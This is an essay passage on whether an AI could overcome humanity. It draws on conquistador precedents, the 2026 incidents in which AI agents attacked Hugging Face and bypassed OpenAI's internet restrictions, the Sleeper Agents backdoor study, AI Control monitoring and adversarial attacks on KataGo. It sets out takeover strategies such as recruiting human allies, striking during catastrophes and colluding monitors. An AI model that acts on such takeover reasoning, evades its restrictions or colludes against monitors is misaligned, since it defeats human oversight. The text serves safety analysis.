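METR's three investigators could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. There was also no comparison group to show how far 1,200 agents would have got without the message board. Researchers need experiments to learn whether language models can build up a culture.

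### Do groups of models build on discoveries?

Forming a shared custom is the easier part. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired language models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The population settled on one name, even though each model could remember only its own recent rounds. Sometimes the population developed a strong preference that individual models didn't show when tested alone. But the shared name was no better than the names it replaced, so agreeing on it wasn't progress.

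A 2024 experiment by Eleni Nisioti and colleagues comes closer to discovery. Groups of language models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as fire and water to make new ones. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups whose members were always all connected. Similar experiments with people have had the same result. A plausible reason is that partly separate subgroups explore different combinations before sharing them, which fits Henrich's worry that an AI collective might be too uniform.

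AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a stronger example of accumulation. Two Gemini models proposed changes to computer programs, and software ran and scored each program. The system kept promising programs and gave them back to the models to change further. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. The models found this new method by building on earlier work, much as Henrich's net makers do when they copy the best net. But AlphaEvolve's designers chose how programs were scored, so the models didn't have to judge which discoveries were worth keeping.

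When nobody can score its work, a group has to notice its own mistakes, which is harder if its members think alike. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so mixing companies' models may add less variety than expected.

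Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

Farrell and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Large models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, so they tend to give the usual answer. As a remedy, the researchers propose building societies of models that have different perspectives and debate one another. Developers could certainly make models more varied, since most current products are designed to give every user a reliable answer rather than to explore unlikely ideas.

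Using similar models together does the least harm when a test can quickly expose their mistakes, as in AlphaEvolve. Running a business provides few such tests. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had an AI manager to check its decisions, but both approved the onion contract, and it was a person who objected.

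## Whether humanity would act together and have AI on its side

People who expect AI to face a hard contest count all of human civilization as its opponent. They assume that people would resist together and that their AI tools would work for them. An AI that won over some people or some of their AI tools would have fewer opponents and more help.

### Three small armies

In April 1519 the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By August 1521 he had overthrown the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses this conquest and two others to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

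Cortés gained allies who resented Aztec rule, and he took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, then drove him out, inflicting heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took the city.

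Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. One of the puppet rulers who followed, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish did not gain full control until 1572.

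The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. In March 1513 he attacked Aden, one of the ports he most wanted, with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 men from India's Malabar coast, and failed to take it. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that the plan was complete by 1513.

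The Aztecs, the Incas and the states around the Indian Ocean had cities, armies, tax systems and centuries of accumulated knowledge, but they still lost to much smaller groups. Cumulative culture therefore doesn't protect a society from such a group, at least when the group can draw on its own civilization.

Kokotajlo attributes the Europeans' conquests to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and the training to use it would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans' advantage in strategy and diplomacy came from experience, since the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

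### Who defeated the Aztecs?

Many historians would object to the way Kokotajlo frames the puzzle. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. The question in these books is instead how people from many groups came to fight on the same side, each for their own reasons. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. According to the publisher's summary of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (Restall 2023), native people saw the conquest as a native civil war in which Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

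The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards, then gave them tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) reports that states in the region usually took tribute from those they defeated and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's leaders therefore had little reason to expect that Spain would try to rule everyone directly. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and came to dominate the whole region.

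The effect of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had begun his campaign, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. It played no part in Albuquerque's victories. Kokotajlo argues that an empire ten thousand times larger than its attackers would still have been a thousand times larger after losing 90% of its strength. A critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it nearly all its ability to fight. For a time, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that qualification after reading three history books.

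*Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (Far Outliers, 2012) reproduces a passage in which Restall attributes the conquistadors' success to disease, native disunity and Spanish steel. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns were scarce and slow, and damp powder wouldn't fire, but a man with a steel sword could fight for hours and suffer only light wounds. Steel swords often kept the Spanish alive until their allies rescued them.

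Restall also says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and he mentions early attempts on Yucatán and a disastrous journey into Amazonia. But Kokotajlo claims in his post that the conquistadors didn't have many failures for each success. Asked about this after a later talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas and starved, but he pointed out that there were no other empires there for them to conquer. If Restall is right, the cases show that a small force can sometimes overthrow a large society, but not that it usually will.

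Albuquerque's case supports an even weaker conclusion. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that, before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and especially by deferring to powerful non-European states. In 1510 a Hindu privateer called Timoji proposed the attack on Goa and brought 2,000 men. The Portuguese took the city easily, lost it within months to an army of 40,000, and recaptured it later that year while its ruler was away fighting someone else. They held a valuable port but didn't control India.

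### An AI with human allies

These explanations have different implications for AI. If disease was decisive, an AI would need to strike during a catastrophe or cause one. If steel was decisive, it would need better weapons or software that its opponents couldn't quickly copy. The Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, so an advantage of this kind may not last. If existing divisions mattered most, the AI would need to find people with enemies, and there are many such people.

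In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades some people to obey, defeats a rival with their help, and uses the victory to attract more followers, and so doesn't have to defeat every opponent at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the contest. Let *H* be humanity's total capacity to fight. Suppose a fraction *f* joins the AI, a fraction *u* stays neutral, and the AI has power *A* of its own. If power simply adds up, the AI's side is stronger when

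*A* > (1 − *u* − 2*f*)*H*.

The 2 is there because everyone who changes sides weakens one side and strengthens the other.

| Share that joins the AI | Share that stays neutral | Power the AI needs, as a share of humanity's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 35% | 30% | none |

In the last row, the AI's human allies are already as strong as its human opponents, so any power of its own would make its side stronger. The calculation doesn't cover why anyone would join the AI. People might not know that they were helping an AI, or they might think a rival government was the greater danger. Tlaxcala's leaders knew the Spanish were dangerous, but allied with them against the Aztecs, who were already their enemies.

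Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are giving the orders, and humans who obey them put down rebellions by those who object. He also thinks AIs might succeed while competing with one another, because the conquistadors did. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while he was conquering Peru.

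Humans have been warned, which is an advantage the Aztecs lacked. Japan faced much stronger Western navies in the 1850s, and its leaders knew what Britain had just done to China. Japan copied Western industry and weapons and stayed independent. But it had several decades to do this, and it went through a civil war during that time.

### How people responded in 2026

The events of 2026 give some idea of how companies and governments react when AI systems cause trouble. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, in some cases as early as April. These disclosures helped other companies learn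 from the failures, but the delays would have been dangerous if an AI had been trying to spread.

Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

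Another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training on 20 September. In response, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was costly for a company seeking new investors, but it was only one company's decision. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

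AI executives discussed slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause development when safeguards were inadequate if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

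On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. Four days earlier the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI's attack for the other's, but it doesn't oblige either government to shut anything down.

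These responses show that companies can react within days or weeks to an incident they can see. They are weaker evidence of collective action, because each company mostly decided for itself and its competitors kept going. Acting alone was enough in these cases, since OpenAI could switch off its own agents without anyone's agreement. Humanity would need to act together only if an AI had escaped its owner's control or if the owner refused to act.

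The incidents also did not involve an AI trying to divide people. An AI in Cortés's position might offer one company a better product or one government a military advantage, and such offers would be hard to refuse because companies and governments don't want to fall behind their rivals.

### Humans with the best tools

An AI's opponents would at least be better equipped than people are now. Grace, who argued that human power comes mostly from society rather than individual intelligence, also thinks we should compare advanced AI with humans who have the best AI tools of the day, not with unaided humans. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

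She distinguishes a tool, which does a piece of work when someone asks, from an agent, which pursues a goal by itself. If people always have tools with the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming lead in the tasks that matter. Even if people fell behind, a small gap would slow the loss of control and leave time to counter it, for instance by subsidizing human involvement.

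She lists three advantages that an agent might keep:

- There may be no equivalent tool, for example if training a system to be that capable always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal, so it can fit every step to it. A tool doing one part of a larger job may not know what the result is for.
- People use their own mental abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who can multiply in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

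Grace thinks the last advantage matters mostly for small, quick tasks. Mental arithmetic might help someone buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large investment has time to find a calculator. The delay from having a person check an AI tool's work also matters mostly for quick tasks. A ten-minute check adds about 2% to a job that takes the tool eight hours, but it makes a one-second job take 601 times as long.

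Grace therefore expects tools to do most large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science, and agents to have a substantial advantage where a strategic situation changes quickly. Cyberattacks and battles are situations of this kind. If she is right, people with tools could keep up in the years before a conflict, while they are designing defences, but might have to hand over many decisions to agents once it started.

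### Do people and AI work well together?

Grace assumes that a person with an AI tool is about as good as an AI with the same ability. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that tested this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

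Vaccaro and her co-authors expressed the 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a *g* of −0.23 means that a randomly chosen score from people working with AI would beat a randomly chosen score from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

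The result depended on the task and on who was better to begin with:

| Type of comparison | Combination against the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.23 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and an AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

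That weakens Grace's comparison, because it implies that people with tools will fall behind the tools alone as AI improves. But the evidence is limited. Most of the experiments asked people to make a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion, and only a handful divided the work so that the person and the AI each did the parts they were better at. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something. Nearly all the AI systems were also older and narrower than today's language models.

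Later studies with language models have found similar problems. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 may have gained so little because they had no training in how to use it.

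Bean and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap among the public. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group. Many left out important symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

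Results look better for business tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop ideas for new products. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams without it. The experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it shows that AI made people more productive but not whether people added anything the AI lacked.

In a contest with a hostile AI, people are worth keeping involved partly because they might catch the one occasion when an AI's advice is meant to harm them. They also make the team worse on average when they overrule good advice. Letting the AI decide would be the simplest way to avoid that loss, but it helps only if people can trust the AI.

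### Chess teams

Chess gives a longer record of how such partnerships change as machines improve. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could use a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines handled short-term calculation, where Kasparov had been stronger, so his advantage shrank.

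In 2005, any combination of people and computers could enter an online chess tournament. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were skilled at deciding which positions to examine and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

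This advantage disappeared once chess programs became so strong that a person overruling one would usually make the move worse. Correspondence players, who have days for each move and may consult programs, still choose what to analyze. But nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. The draws could mean that people add nothing, or that chess leaves no room for anyone to add much.

For perhaps ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue, a person with a chess program could play better than the program alone. A similar period in science or military planning would help people prepare, if they used it. It might be much shorter, because AI systems now improve faster than chess programs did.

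### How amateurs beat a Go program

A more encouraging case comes from Go. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary used about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

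Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. A beginner can see that stones with no free points next to them will be captured. KataGo treated its ring as safe until it was too late to save it, possibly because such rings are rare in normal games.

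Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. He could also beat other leading programs this way. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make a blunder that an amateur can exploit.

KataGo's developers began training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained a new adversary and then trained KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the program's neural network with a different type. The defences worked fairly well against the old attack, but newly trained adversaries still beat each defended program in roughly 80% to 90% of games. Most of these adversaries used another form of the same ring.

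This supports the idea that people could find weaknesses in an AI far more capable than they are, and that the weaknesses might be hard to repair. But it was an AI that found this weakness, and the researchers needed a copy of KataGo that didn't change, access to its internal calculations, and a vast number of practice games they could lose without consequence. People facing a hostile AI that had escaped would probably have none of these, though its developers might still have a copy to practise on.

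The same weakness could also hurt the defenders. If developers can't secure a superhuman Go program against one trick after years of work, they may not be able to secure the AI tools that guard a power station either. An attacker with a copy of such a tool could practise against it in private.

### Whose side the tools are on

AI tools add to humanity's strength only if they don't work for the AI that people are resisting. Suppose AI systems came to provide 40% of humanity's capacity to fight, and all of them changed sides while nobody stayed neutral. By the earlier formula, the hostile AI would then need only 20% as much power of its own as humanity had at the start. People would lose more from such a switch as their tools improved.

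This could happen through a hidden loyalty. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and that those systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build until the military deployed one. Forethought is worried about people who want to seize power, but a model with goals of its own that helped train its successors could use the same route.

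Such hidden behaviour is technically possible. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one method taught some models to hide it better. The researchers trained the models to behave this way on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

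Even without a hidden loyalty, copies of one model might cooperate easily. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves without being told to. If a company's security monitor and the agents it watches are the same model, the company can't assume the monitor will report them.

A weaker AI that people have good reason to trust could help them monitor a stronger one. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a back door in them. GPT-3.5, which they assumed was too weak to plot against them, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people checked a small number of those with the highest ratings. This caught many more back doors than checking programs at random would have. The method becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the two models grows, because a much more capable model can write a back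 door that the monitor doesn't understand.

Using AIs from several companies might also help. If three AI monitors each have an independent 20% chance of siding with a hostile AI, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three will. But if they tend to side with it in the same situations, because they were trained on the same data or on one another's output, that chance could be as high as 20%.

Independence between AI systems helps when one loyal monitor is enough to raise the alarm, but it can do harm when one disloyal system is enough to cause a disaster, for example if each system controls its own weapons. If each of three independent systems has a 20% chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. People would therefore want many different AIs as monitors, but very few that are able to cause a disaster.
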